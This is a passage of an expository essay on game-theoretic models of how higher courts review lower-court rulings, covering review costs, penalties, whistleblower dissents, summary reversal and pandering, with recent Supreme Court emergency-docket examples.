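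Lower courts may also comply for reasons unrelated to review. Kastellec contrasts models like these with "team" models, which assume that judges at every level want the same outcomes and make mistakes only because they lack time or information. In a court system where that is true, there are no disputed cases, and a higher court reviews rulings to correct those mistakes.

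## How review cost, penalties and unequal stakes set the limit

In the running example, a principal who knows the facts of every case can sustain compliance up to 0.443. This limit depends on how much a review may cost her, how much a reversal hurts the agent, and how the two courts' stakes in each case are related.

### Unequal stakes

Beim and colleagues trace the limit to cases with *unequal stakes*, in which the lower court cares a lot about the outcome while the higher court cares little compared with the cost of a review. The stakes are unequal within a particular case, and the lower court need not care more than the higher court overall. In the running example, each court's stake averages 0.4 across the disputed cases, yet the lower court still violates in 45 per cent of them.

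To make this exact, let *a* be the agent's stake in a disputed case and *p* the principal's, and suppose she knows the facts. She reviews a violation with probability *p*/*K*. He wins *a* if she doesn't review and loses *e* if she does, so a violation pays when

*a*/*e* > *p*/(*K* − *p*).

The left side is his stake relative to the penalty. The right side is the odds of a review, the chance that she reviews divided by the chance that she doesn't. For the purposes of the limit, a case has unequal stakes when this inequality holds.

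On the running line, *a* is *x* and *p* is 0.8 − *x*, so one stake rises as fast as the other falls. At *x* = 0.1 the agent compares 0.125 with odds of 2.33 and complies, while at *x* = 0.7 he compares 0.875 with odds of 0.11 and defies her. The two values he compares are equal at *x* = 0.443.

The stakes in a disputed case on this line always add up to 0.8, so they are never both large or both small. In real cases they can be. In a murder trial that turns on the seized evidence, both courts might have a stake of 0.7. The agent then compares 0.875 with 2.33 and complies, although he cares as much about this case as about the one at 0.7 on the line. In a dispute over a small fine, both stakes might be 0.1. He then compares 0.125 with 0.111 and does better by violating, but his expected gain is only 0.01. If the penalty were 1 instead of 0.8, he would comply.

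Suppose the two stakes matched in every disputed case and were spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. Each court would have as much at stake overall as it does on the running line. But the agent would violate only when both stakes were below 0.2, which is a quarter of the disputed cases, and a penalty of 1 would stop all violations. No finite penalty can stop them all on the running line, because at the principal's threshold she has nothing at stake and he has 0.8, the most he has in any disputed case.

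So when the principal knows the facts and her review cost can fall to zero, the argument against full compliance needs this pairing in addition to its four premises. The agent must still care about some cases that she barely minds losing. (If she sees only the ruling, full compliance fails even with matched stakes.)

### Raising the review cost

At the compliance limit *c*, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Rearranging gives the distance between the limit and full compliance:

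0.8 − *c* = *K* · *c*/(*c* + *e*).

With *e* at 0.8, this simplifies to *c*² + *Kc* − 0.64 = 0. The table shows the solutions for different values of *K*, along with the cutpoint when the principal sees only the ruling.

| Highest review cost *K* | Compliance limit | Chance of review at the limit | Cutpoint if she sees only the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.443 | 36% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 26% | 0.12 |
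| 5 | 0.125 | 14% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 7% | 0.03 |

When *K* is 10, the principal would review even the worst possible violation only 8 per cent of the time, and the agent rules as he likes in 92 per cent of the disputed cases. Even if she knew every fact, compliance would rise only from 0.03 to 0.064.

### Why penalties work here

With *K* held at 1, raising the penalty from 0.8 to 2 raises the limit from 0.443 to 0.576. A penalty of 10 raises it to 0.732, and a penalty of 100 to 0.792. The limit never reaches 0.8, because the distance in the formula above stays positive for any finite *e*. Compliance up to 0.79 would require a penalty of about 78, nearly a hundred times the most that the agent can win in a disputed case. Halving *K* to 0.5, with the penalty still at 0.8, would raise the limit to 0.588, slightly more than with a penalty of 2.

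In the two-by-two inspection game, a heavier penalty only made the principal review less. Here, if she knows the facts, her chance of reviewing a given violation depends only on her stake in it and her costs. A heavier penalty therefore doesn't lead her to review that violation less often, so it increases the agent's risk.

Penalties also had no effect when the reviewer knew the facts and the agent knew her cost, because he never risked a reversal. When her cost is random and can fall to zero, any violation she would want corrected has some chance of being reviewed, so a heavier penalty deters the agent more.

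The penalty's effect therefore depends on how unpredictable the review cost is. In the next table, the principal knows the facts and the average review cost is always 0.5, but its spread differs.

| Review cost | Limit with penalty 0.1 | Limit with penalty 0.8 | Limit with penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

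In the middle row the limit can't exceed 0.4, however heavy the penalty. Beyond that point the principal loses less than 0.4 from a violation, and her review cost is never below 0.4. An unpredictable review cost helps her when the penalty is heavy but harms her when it is light, because an agent with only 0.1 to lose will gamble on violations that she would certainly have reviewed at a fixed cost of 0.5.

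If she sees only the ruling, she reviews less as the penalty rises, but only because compliance improves and leaves her less to correct. When the cost can again be anywhere from 0 to 1, raising the penalty from 0.8 to 2 and then 10 lowers her review rate from 21.6 to 15 and then 5.5 per cent, and raises the agent's cutpoint from 0.22 to 0.36 and then 0.59.

### What keeps penalties small

A principal can raise penalties only so far, because a fine can't take more than a person has. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) starts from the well-known result in the economics of enforcement that, under certain conditions, the best fine takes a person's entire wealth, which lets the authorities save money by catching few offenders. This result assumes that the authorities can promise a detection rate and keep to it. Polinsky and Shavell show that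 when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below the wealth of most.

Fairness also limits penalties. An English court won't enforce an agreed penalty for breach of contract if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest, a test the UK Supreme Court set in *Cavendish v Makdessi* in 2015. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a preprint by the head of a compliance firm, combines this limit with a firm's limited wealth, so that its promise to pay if its work fails is worth no more than what it can pay or what a court will enforce, whichever is less.

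A principal who wants to eliminate the last violations will find it especially hard to keep the penalty proportionate to the harm. With a penalty of 10, the remaining violations lie between 0.732 and 0.8, and each harms her by less than 0.07, so the penalty would be more than 140 times the harm.

In public institutions, job security often limits the penalties a superior can impose. *Delegation without Commitment* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2017) cites judges with life tenure, and also civil servants, whose superiors often can't easily dismiss them or change their pay. Judges might still hope for promotion, but it is rare. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (Davidson, Lera and Mahari, 2026) followed 2,588 US district judges and found 232 promotions to the courts of appeals, or one for every 156 years of the judges' combined service. A reversal rate one standard deviation higher was associated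 with about 15 per cent lower odds of promotion in a given year. The odds were about eight times as high when the sitting president belonged to the same party as the president who had appointed the judge.

Even that 15 per cent may not measure a penalty for reversal, since judges who are often reversed may also be weaker candidates in other ways. Courts of appeals assign cases to panels at random, and some panels reverse more often than others, so Davidson and colleagues tested whether judges whose cases went to the harsher panels were less likely to be promoted. The test was inconclusive. It also covered only reversals by courts of appeals, and a reversal by the Supreme Court could affect promotion differently.

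The reviewer's possible mistakes are another reason for restraint. In the running example she reverses only violations, because a review reveals all the facts. Suppose instead that a correct liberal ruling has a 1 per cent chance of reversal. With a penalty of 0.8 this hardly matters. With a penalty of 100, a liberal ruling at 0.9 gives the agent an expected gain of 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, and an expected loss of 0.01 × 100, or 1. He would therefore uphold a search that both courts consider unlawful, and the principal could no longer trust his conservative rulings.

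### Bias, honest error and who really decides

The agent in the running example makes no mistakes, so every violation is deliberate. In *Judicial Auditing*, Spitzer and Talley (2000) compare review of a biased lower court with review of an imprecise one. They find that when a higher court is worried about bias, it decides whether to review based on which way the lower court ruled, as the principal does when she ignores conservative rulings and suspects liberal ones. Review for imprecision tends to be evenhanded, since an honest mistake can go in either direction. A heavier penalty is also less useful against imprecision. It may make the agent more careful, but it can't change a choice he already believes is correct.

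Spitzer and Talley also suggest that political diversity among the first deciders can save review costs. Their 2000 model treated the reviewing court as a single actor. Their 2011 paper, *Left, Right, and Center*, replaced it with a panel whose members must hear the appeal but choose how closely to examine it. The members furthest from the panel's median have the greatest incentive to look for information, sometimes in cases that nobody on a like-minded panel would examine. A group can therefore review more than its average member's stake would suggest.

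Talley's *A Model of Hierarchical Judicial Auditing* relates the cost of review, the difference in ideology and the lower court's measurement error to how "formal" and "real" authority are divided between the courts. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is actual control over the outcome. In the running example, the principal has formal authority over every case. But even when she knows the facts, the agent gets the outcome he wants in about 37 per cent of the disputed cases, after allowing for reversals. If *K* is 10, he gets it in about 89 per cent.

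The principal is better off with an agent who shares more of her views, even though she wins a smaller share of their disagreements. When the agent's threshold moves from 0 to 0.4, halfway to the principal's, and *K* is back at 1, his compliance cutpoint rises from 0.443 to 0.6. He then gets his way against her wishes in 18 per cent of all cases, down from 29 per cent, but in 45 per cent of the cases they dispute, up from 37 per cent. His share of the disputes rises because the ones that disappear are those she cared about most, and those that remain are seldom worth a review.

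### A principal who knows part of the facts

Baker and Kornhauser consider a principal who sees more than the ruling but not all the facts. For example, an appellate court can read the contract in a dispute but can't watch the key witness testify. In their model, the principal can reverse at no cost but never learns the hidden facts, so the risk of overturning a correct ruling takes the place of the review cost.

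Each claim has a visible part *x* and a hidden part *y*, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The principal wants to accept the claim if *x* + *y* is above 1. A biased agent puts too much weight on *y*, which only he can see, and wants to accept the claim if *y* is above 0.5.

Suppose she knows the agent is biased. If *x* is 0.4, she wants to accept claims with *y* above 0.6, but the agent accepts those above 0.5. Four in five of his acceptances are correct by her standard and the rest fall only slightly short, so she lets them all stand. She defers completely whenever *x* is between 0.25 and 0.75. If she thought there was a 75 per cent chance the agent shared her preferences, that range would widen to about 0.17 to 0.83.

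If *x* is 0.1, she wants to accept only claims with *y* above 0.9. If the agent accepted everything above 0.5, she would reverse him. In equilibrium he accepts only claims above 0.8, and she reverses a share 0.3/(0.3 + *e*) of his acceptances. Raising the penalty *e* from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces that share from 50 to 25 per cent, but his cutpoint stays at 0.8.

This is Tsebelis's result again, because the principal's payoffs contain nothing random. The stakes are also unequal again. In the claims between 0.8 and 0.9, which he wrongly accepts, he has at least 0.3 at stake and she has at most 0.1.

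The reviewer never reverses a ruling that agrees with what the visible facts led her to expect. Baker and Kornhauser give the example of habeas petitions, in which prisoners challenge their detention. An appellate court that expects a trial court to deny nearly all of them has no reason to reverse a denial. A grant suggests a possible error, but the appellate court may still let it stand if the case looks close on the facts it can see.

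## Alarms raised by third parties

A principal may not need to search for violations if someone else will tell her about them. The losing party was at the hearing and knows the facts, as does a lower-court judge who disagreed with the ruling. If they report violations, the principal can review only the rulings they complain about. Finding violations then takes her almost no effort, although she still has to put effort into a review before she can correct one.

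### Patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, applied this idea to the US Congress, which oversees agencies that may want different policies from its own. Congress can examine the agencies' work on its own initiative ("police patrols") or wait for citizens and interest groups to complain ("fire alarms"). McCubbins and Schwartz argue that waiting is often more efficient, because the complainants do the work of finding violations. A legislature that rarely investigates its agencies may therefore still control them.

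Courts have little choice in the matter, since American judges can decide only the cases that parties bring to them.

Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, warn that a principal who relies on alarms has to consider the interests of whoever raises them. They cite work by Canice Prendergast on officials who grant or deny benefits. Applicants complain when an official wrongly turns them down but not when he wrongly approves them, much as students complain only about grades that are too low. An official who wants to avoid complaints can therefore approve everyone. This bias does no harm in the running example, because every violation is a liberal ruling and the side that wanted the evidence admitted has good reason to complain.

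### Appeals that pick out the wrong decisions

*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an alarm that works almost perfectly. A judge chooses an amount, such as an award of damages, and either litigant can pay to appeal. The appeals court then replaces a wrong amount with the correct one.

Suppose the correct award is 100, an appeal costs each litigant 10, and the judge would like to award 150. The litigant who has to pay would appeal an award of 150, spending 10 to save 50. At 110, an appeal would save no more than it costs. The judge therefore awards 110 and nobody appeals. The threat of appeal has lowered the award by 40, and the penalty for reversal is irrelevant because the judge never incurs it.

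Shavell compares appeals by litigants with random checks of decisions. An authority that checks at random must keep paying for checks even when every judge behaves well, because it can't tell good decisions from bad ones beforehand. Litigants can recognize a bad decision, so they appeal only when the error is large enough to justify the cost.

The remaining error of 10 depends on what an appeal costs the litigants. If the state paid their costs, the judge would award exactly 100, and the subsidy would cost nothing because no appeals would occur. (If judges can't predict who will appeal, some appeals do occur, and the subsidy may cost more than it is worth.)

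This apparent full compliance requires the court to hear every appeal, however little it cares about the correction. Neither the principal in the running example nor the Supreme Court promises to do that. Shavell also considers a court that can refuse appeals when the correction is worth less than the litigants' costs. In one of his examples, the judge would like to choose 2 and the appeals court wants 10. The judge chooses 8 when the court must hear every appeal, and about 6.5 when it can refuse. In another example, the court has much less at stake and would refuse every appeal. The judge therefore chooses 2, even though the litigants know as much as before and are just as willing to complain. Shavell notes that society may still gain from the refusals, since those appeals would have cost more than they achieved.

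### Adding a whistleblower to the running example

Beim and colleagues study alarms when the principal can ignore them. They add a *whistleblower* to the game between the two courts. This could be a judge on a three-judge panel who disagrees with the other two, an interest group that files a brief, or the government's lawyer asking the Supreme Court to take a case. For simplicity they call every alarm a *dissent*. The game has three steps:

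1. The agent and the whistleblower both see the facts, and the agent rules.
2. The whistleblower either dissents, at a cost *d*, or stays silent.
3. The principal sees the ruling and any dissent, but not the facts, and decides whether to review. As before, only she knows her review cost.

A dissent helps the whistleblower only if it leads to a review that would not otherwise have happened. Let *T* be the whistleblower's own threshold, so that reversing a violation at *x* is worth *T* − *x* to them. If a dissent raises the chance of review from *s* to *r*, it is worth its cost when

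(*T* − *x*)(*r* − *s*) > *d*.

Suppose the whistleblower shares the principal's threshold of 0.8, the case lies at 0.4, and a dissent would raise the chance of review from 11 to 36 per cent. The dissent is then worth 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1. A colleague on the same court may also be somewhat embarrassed if the ruling is reversed, which makes dissent less attractive.

The whistleblower gains less from dissenting as cases move up the line towards *T*. They therefore report violations up to some point *w* and stay silent about the rest. They never dissent from a ruling that the principal would uphold, because a review would reveal the facts and the ruling would stand.

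When the principal sees a dissent, she knows that the ruling is a violation and that it lies somewhere between the agent's cutpoint *c* and the whistleblower's cutpoint *w*. She expects to gain 0.8 − (*c* + *w*)/2 from a review. If the agent complies up to 0.3 and the whistleblower reports up to 0.5, a review is worth 0.4 to her. If the whistleblower reported up to 0.7, a review would be worth only 0.3. A violation at 0.3 would be just as serious, but she could not tell it from the milder violations between 0.5 and 0.7 that would also be reported.

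The absence of a dissent also gives the reviewer information, because a liberal ruling without one is either correct or a violation above *w*. Reviewing such a ruling is therefore worth (0.8 − *w*)²/(2(1 − *w*)), or 0.09 when *w* is 0.5. The reviewer has less reason to review these rulings when the whistleblower reports more violations.

### Too few alarms and too many

The table shows what happens in the running example as the whistleblower reports more. For now, *w* is given and the two courts respond to it.

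| Whistleblower reports violations up to | Agent's cutpoint | Cases that draw a dissent | Chance of review after a dissent | Chance of review after a liberal ruling without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | none | 58% | 22% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | none | 45% | 16% |
| 0.443 | 0.443 | none | 36% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.369 | 23% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.281 | 52% | 26% | 0% |

A whistleblower who reports only up to 0.1 has no effect. The agent already complies up to 0.22 without any alarms, so he never commits the violations this whistleblower would report.

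When the whistleblower's reporting limit is between 0.22 and the compliance limit of 0.443, the prospect of a dissent deters some violations, and no dissent ever occurs. Suppose the whistleblower reports violations in cases up to 0.35. In a case at 0.3, the agent would risk a violation if he faced only the 16 per cent chance of review that follows silence, but he complies because a dissent would raise that chance to 45 per cent. At 0.36 he knows the whistleblower will stay silent, so he violates. His cutpoint is therefore exactly 0.35. Because there are no dissents to count, an observer might wrongly conclude that the whistleblower has no effect.

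This result depends on an assumption about how the principal would interpret a dissent she never expects to see. Beim and colleagues assume she would place the case exactly at the agent's cutpoint. That is the mildest violation a whistleblower in this range would report, so the assumption doesn't exaggerate the threat of reversal.

Above 0.443, a dissent can't deter the agent, because he would risk a violation even if the principal knew all the facts. It only adds milder violations to the ones dissents already report, which makes the principal less likely to act on any of them. The agent can then get away with more serious violations, so he complies less.

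Suppose the whistleblower reports every violation. A dissent then tells the principal only that the case lies between *c* and 0.8, where her average stake is (0.8 − *c*)/2. That is also the chance that she reviews. Putting it into the formula for the agent's cutpoint gives

*c*² + 2*c* − 0.64 = 0,

and the positive solution is about 0.281. To check, the chance of review is (0.8 − 0.281)/2, or about 26 per cent, and at that rate the agent complies up to 0.8 × 0.26/0.74, which is again about 0.281. A fully informed principal would get the same cutpoint if her highest review cost were 2 instead of 1. In both cases she is half as likely to review the violation at the cutpoint as she would be if she knew the facts and *K* were 1.

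The principal responds less to alarms because more of them concern violations that hardly matter to her. Cameron and Gordon compare this to the boy who cried wolf, but the comparison is slightly misleading, because the boy lied and every alarm here is true.

She is still better off with too many alarms than with none. Counting both the violations that stand and the reviews she conducts, she loses an average of 0.150 per case without a whistleblower, 0.117 if the whistleblower reports everything, and 0.060 if the reports stop at 0.443. If she knew the facts of every case, she would lose 0.056. A whistleblower who stops at the right point is therefore worth almost as much to her as complete information.

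### What an alarm should cost

The cost of a dissent affects which violations the whistleblower reports. If dissents are free, a whistleblower with the principal's threshold reports every violation, and the agent complies only up to 0.281. If a dissent costs about 0.086, the same whistleblower stops reporting at 0.443, and compliance reaches its maximum. If it costs more than about 0.21, the whistleblower no longer reports any violation that the agent would want to commit, and the agent's cutpoint falls back to 0.22. The principal therefore benefits when dissents are moderately costly, even though she receives none of the money or effort that the whistleblower spends.

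Beim and colleagues use this to explain why outsiders face a higher cost than judges. A judge who shares in the embarrassment of a reversal already has a reason not to dissent. If the whistleblower in the example suffered a tenth of the agent's penalty, the best cost of a dissent would fall from 0.086 to about 0.067.

The justices learn little from the mere fact that a losing party has petitioned the Supreme Court, since thousands do so every year. The solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the Court, makes far fewer requests for review. Beim and colleagues suggest that this rarity helps explain why the justices pay more attention to these requests than to dissents by lower-court judges. They acknowledge that the solicitor general also has skilled lawyers and a long relationship with the justices, so rarity may not be the main reason.

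In this model, a principal who can impose heavier penalties should encourage more alarms, even though she might seem to need them less. Raising the penalty from 0.8 to 2 raises the compliance limit to 0.576, so dissents can deter violations further up the line. The whistleblower will report that far only if the cost of a dissent falls from 0.086 to about 0.037.

### Why even a perfect ally reports too much

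A whistleblower who can dissent at no cost might report too much simply because the principal bears the cost of the reviews. Beim and colleagues therefore consider a perfect ally, who has the principal's threshold and counts her review costs as their own. This ally incurs no cost from dissenting and no penalty from reversals. In the running example, the ally reports violations up to about 0.625, and the agent complies up to about 0.357, which is better than 0.281 but well short of 0.443.

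For example, a violation at 0.6 causes the principal a loss of 0.2 if it stands. At these cutpoints, she reviews after a dissent if her review cost is below 0.31, and after silence if it is below 0.04. The dissent therefore changes her decision only when her cost lies between those values, where it averages about 0.175. Since the correction is worth 0.2, the ally expects a small net gain and dissents.

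The ally is right to dissent over a small violation if that case is considered alone. But because the principal knows that the ally dissents in such cases, she takes every dissent a little less seriously, and the agent responds by violating in cases that matter more to her. The ally ignores this harm because the agent has already ruled by the time the ally can speak. If the ally could promise in advance to stay silent about small violations, the ally would. The principal would prefer a whistleblower slightly less strict than she is, who would leave more small violations unreported.

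The usual advice in the study of delegation is to appoint the person whose preferences are closest to one's own, which political scientists call the "ally principle". In this model, the principle holds for the agent, since an agent who shared the principal's threshold would always comply, but it fails for the whistleblower. The model also predicts that a conservative higher court will be more likely to review a liberal ruling when the dissenter is fairly liberal than when the dissenter is very conservative, because the liberal judge dissents only from more serious violations.

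### Settled law, truthful alarms and a single case

As in the other court models, the law is settled, so a dissent conveys only facts. In a new area of law, a dissent might also help the principal decide what the rule should be, and small disagreements could matter for later cases. The agent in the model can only choose between a liberal and a conservative ruling. Real judges can also bargain over the wording and scope of an opinion, and a majority may offer a compromise to avoid a dissent.

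Alarms are truthful in the model because the whistleblower knows the facts and a review reveals them perfectly. Shavell names three conditions that often fail outside courts: the third party must be able to see what the agent did, be able to report it credibly and have a motive to do so. An employee who notices that a manager often arrives late may be unable to prove it or may fear retaliation. The agent might also pay the third party to keep quiet.

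Beim and colleagues also consider only one case. A judge who expected to face the same higher court many times might hold back small complaints to build a reputation for serious ones.

Even under these assumptions, the model can have a second kind of equilibrium, in which the whistleblower signals only minor violations. The principal treats the signal as a reason not to review, so silence is more cause for concern than a signal. Beim and colleagues leave these equilibria out of their main analysis and note that they don't always exist. They add that such a signal is easier to interpret as a concurring opinion than as a dissent.

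### Dissents that make review cheaper

Alarms have more power in an earlier model, from Kastellec (2007), *Panel Composition and Judicial Compliance on the US Courts of Appeals*. There, a dissent lowers the principal's review cost, because the dissenting opinion guides the justices and their clerks through the dispute and saves them time. It gives her no new information about a violation, since the model assumes that she already knows the facts. The model also assumes that everyone knows her review cost.

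With a fixed review cost of 0.1, the agent in the running example complies up to 0.7 when there is no whistleblower. He complies up to 0.75 if a dissent would halve the cost, and up to 0.79 if it would cut the cost by nine tenths. Nobody dissents, because the agent can predict exactly which dissents would lead to a review. The gap closes only as the cost of a review after a dissent approaches zero.

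Beim and colleagues say that the threat of dissent in this model is sometimes enough to produce full compliance. That is true only in the extreme case where a dissent reduces the cost of review almost to zero. Kastellec himself claims only that panels of judges increase the Supreme Court's control without making it perfect.

Even with nearly free reviews, the whistleblower must care enough to dissent in the closest cases. In a case at 0.79, a whistleblower with a threshold of 0.8 has only 0.01 at stake and wouldn't spend 0.02 on a dissent, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would. A more extreme whistleblower therefore helps the principal in this model, whereas in the later model they may dissent so often that compliance falls. The models differ because Kastellec's principal knows the facts and has nothing to infer from a dissent. Kastellec suspects that dissents would become less useful if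 they were common, but his model holds their usefulness fixed.

The most important assumption is that a dissent lowers the review cost. In the later model, a dissent only provides information, which can't change the compliance limit. If a dissent also halved the principal's review cost in the running example, so that the cost after a dissent was never above 0.5, the highest cutpoint that dissents could sustain would rise from 0.443 to 0.588.

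## Reversal without a full review

Even with alarms, the principal must conduct a costly review before she can reverse a ruling. With *summary reversal*, she can reverse a suspicious ruling without examining the case, as a journal editor can reject a weak paper without sending it to referees. The only drawback is that she may overturn a correct ruling.

Reversal without full review works very well in the running example. If the agent complies up to *c*, his liberal rulings come from cases spread evenly between *c* and 1, and on average she does better to let them stand only if their midpoint is at least 0.8, which requires *c* to be at least 0.6. If he complied less, she would reverse every liberal ruling she didn't review, and he would gain nothing from any violation. If he complied more, she would stop reversing without review, and full review alone can sustain compliance only up to 0.22.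 In equilibrium he therefore complies up to 0.6, well beyond the compliance limit of 0.443. She reviews 5 per cent of his liberal rulings and summarily reverses about 38 per cent.

Her average loss per case falls from 0.150 to about 0.02. But she would lose 0.02 even if she admitted the evidence in every case without reading any rulings. She would then be wrong only above 0.8, where she has little at stake. Summary reversal succeeds here largely because she barely needs what the agent knows.

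### The least compliance she will accept

Hirsch and colleagues study a principal who doesn't know whether her agent is *aligned*, with the same threshold as hers, or *misaligned*, with a lower one. The agent knows his own type. This setup is a reasonable model of the Supreme Court, which oversees hundreds of federal judges and often reviews panels whose members have bargained with one another. After seeing a ruling, the principal can conduct a costly full review, let the ruling stand or reverse it summarily. The agent suffers the same penalty for a reversal with or without a full review.

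Suppose her threshold is 2/3 and the agent is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Both types rule liberally above 2/3, and letting those correct rulings stand is worth (1/3)²/2 to her per case. A misaligned agent who complies up to *c* also rules liberally between *c* and 2/3, which costs her (2/3 − *c*)²/2, but she faces such an agent only half the time. If she doesn't review a liberal ruling, she is willing to let it stand only if

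½ × (2/3 − *c*)²/2 ≤ (1/3)²/2.

This means that 2/3 − *c* can be at most 0.471, so the misaligned agent must comply up to about 0.195 or she will reverse every liberal ruling on sight. For a threshold *H* and a probability *m* that the agent is misaligned, the minimum is

*H* − (1 − *H*)/√*m*.

With *H* still at 2/3, the minimum would be 1/3 if she were sure the agent was misaligned, and zero if the chance of misalignment were only one in four. The more she trusts her agents, the less compliance this threat can force from misaligned ones.

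The threat of full review may by itself produce more compliance than the minimum. In the running example, the misaligned agent's threshold is 0 and *K* is 1. With a penalty of 2, the threat makes him comply up to 0.207, so she doesn't need to reverse any rulings without a full review. With a penalty of 0.8, he complies only up to 0.114, which is below the minimum, so she must reverse some liberal rulings without a full review.

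### Why aligned agents pander

Those reversals also affect agents who ruled correctly. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 and an aligned agent has a case at 0.7. He and the principal both want the evidence excluded, but each has only 0.033 at stake. In equilibrium, the principal summarily reverses about 10 per cent of liberal rulings. If the agent excludes the evidence, he can expect to gain about 0.03 from the outcome and lose 0.08 from the risk of the penalty, so he admits it.

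This is *pandering*, in which the agent chooses what the principal expects to be right even though he knows the facts point the other way. In this example, the aligned agent panders in every case between 0.667 and 0.752. The misaligned agent complies up to 0.203, slightly above the minimum, because pandering leaves fewer correct liberal rulings to offset his violations.

Hirsch and colleagues prove that summary reversal and pandering always occur together. Without summary reversal, a correct liberal ruling is safe because a full review would confirm it, so nobody has a reason to pander. If the reviewer sometimes reversed liberal rulings without a full review but nobody pandered, all conservative rulings would be correct. She would then never review them, and an agent could issue one without risk. An aligned agent with a case just above the threshold would therefore start to pander, because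 ruling conservatively would avoid the penalty and give up only an outcome he barely cares about.

Pandering also undoes the "Nixon goes to China" result, in which a ruling against the agent's known bias never needs a review. A conservative ruling may now come from an aligned agent who was afraid to exclude the evidence. In the example, reviewing a conservative ruling is worth only about 0.004 to the principal, compared with 0.103 for a liberal one, so she rarely reviews conservative rulings.

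Pandering can reinforce itself. As aligned agents issue fewer liberal rulings, those that remain look more suspicious, and misaligned agents have to comply more to avoid certain reversal. Getting them to comply more takes more summary reversals, which further deter aligned agents from ruling liberally. For some parameter values, Hirsch and colleagues find three equilibria with different amounts of pandering, including one in which aligned agents never rule liberally.

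The principal would often gain by reversing less, but she has no reason to hold back in any particular case. An agent who has just ruled liberally has evidently not pandered, and sparing him can't change what he has already done. According to Hirsch and colleagues, earlier Supreme Courts tried to restrain themselves through norms, such as requiring six votes for a summary reversal and reserving it for clear and egregious errors.

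### Better rulings, less useful reviews

Despite the pandering, the agents' rulings improve on average from the principal's point of view. She reverses some liberal rulings without a full review and lets others stand, so she must be indifferent between the two. The agents' rulings as a whole are therefore exactly as good for her as getting the conservative outcome in every case. Without summary reversal they would have been worse than that, because otherwise she would not have wanted to use it.

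She can still end up worse off, because full reviews recover less. Suppose her threshold is 0.6, the agent is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and the misaligned agent cares so much about the liberal outcome that full review alone never makes him comply. To force even the minimum compliance from him, she has to reverse nearly every liberal ruling that she doesn't review. The aligned agent then never rules liberally, and the misaligned agent complies up to 0.2.

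| Principal's average loss per case | Full review only | With summary reversal |
|---|---|---|
| If every ruling stood | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| After full reviews, with *K* at 1 | 0.084 | 0.077 |
| After full reviews, with *K* at 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.063 |

(Hirsch and colleagues assume that *K* is at least 1 but use 0.2 in two of their figures, and the formulas still hold there.)

When the cost of review is low, she would catch many of the misaligned agent's worst violations even without summary reversal. Summary reversal deters those violations but replaces them with the aligned agent's mistakes, which are scattered among the conservative rulings and less rewarding to look for. With *K* at 0.2, reviews recover 0.029 per case without summary reversal and only 0.017 with it.

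Hirsch and colleagues prove that she gains from the power to reverse summarily if full review is costly enough. She loses if her threshold is moderate, meaning she only weakly prefers the conservative outcome before learning the facts, and the misaligned agent is extreme. The harm looks small, though. If *K* is 1 and the agents are the same as in the table, she would be worse off only if her threshold lay between about 0.586 and 0.588. Below that range she would never want to reverse summarily.

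### Penalties that frighten the wrong agent

A heavier penalty makes the misaligned agent comply more readily, so the principal needs fewer summary reversals to keep him at the minimum. It also makes the aligned agent more afraid of the ones that remain. Either effect can dominate, as the earlier example with a threshold of 2/3 shows:

| Penalty for both types | Aligned agent panders up to |
|---|---|
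| 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | no pandering |

When the penalty for reversal is 0.01, the principal has to reverse most liberal rulings, but the aligned agent hardly minds. At 0.1, she still reverses often, and he now has reason to fear it. At 2, full review is enough by itself to keep the misaligned agent above the minimum. A principal who could raise the penalty only slightly might therefore do better to leave it unchanged.

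### Summary and emergency orders at the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court has relied heavily on quick procedures in recent years. Besides issuing summary reversals, it rules on emergency applications, often by granting a *stay*, which blocks a lower court's order while the appeal continues. According to a ProPublica analysis listed under Techdirt's *emergency docket* tag, the term that ended in October 2025 was the first in which the Court decided more cases this way than after oral argument.

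The reversal in *District of Columbia v. R.W.*, the police-stop case, comes close to the model because a conservative higher court overturned a liberal ruling without hearing argument. But the justices had the lower court's account of the facts and wrote their own opinion, so they knew far more than a principal who sees only the ruling.

A week later, in April 2026, the Court gave much less explanation in another case. In November 2025 a panel of three federal judges had found that race motivated Texas's new congressional map. The Supreme Court stayed that ruling in December, and on April 27 it reversed the panel in *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens*, citing only the reasons in the December order. Vladeck, in *223. The Revealing Summary Reversal in LULAC*, contrasts that order's two paragraphs of analysis with the detailed record of evidence the panel had compiled. Texas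 itself had asked for oral argument so that the justices could give guidance for future cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *SCOTUS Summarily Reverses Three-Judge Panel In Mandatory Jurisdiction Case Based On Earlier* (2026).

President Trump appointed the judge who probably wrote the panel's opinion, which supports the assumption that a higher court can't always predict how a judge will lean. The case fits the model less well in another respect, because the law obliges the justices to decide redistricting appeals of this kind, whereas the principal in the model can ignore any ruling.

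The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Supreme Court's Emergency Docket Meets The Inferior Courts' Emergency Dockets* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in March 2026 from an emergency order about California schools, objected to "scant and, frankly, inadequate briefing", the lack of oral argument and the short time allowed. This is the model's trade-off between speed and information. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied in a concurrence, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justices Debate Emergency Docket in Parental Rights / Gender Transition Concealment Case* (2026), that the Court's view of such a case is only preliminary. Unlike a reversal in the model, which ends the case, a stay can lapse or give way to a different final judgment.

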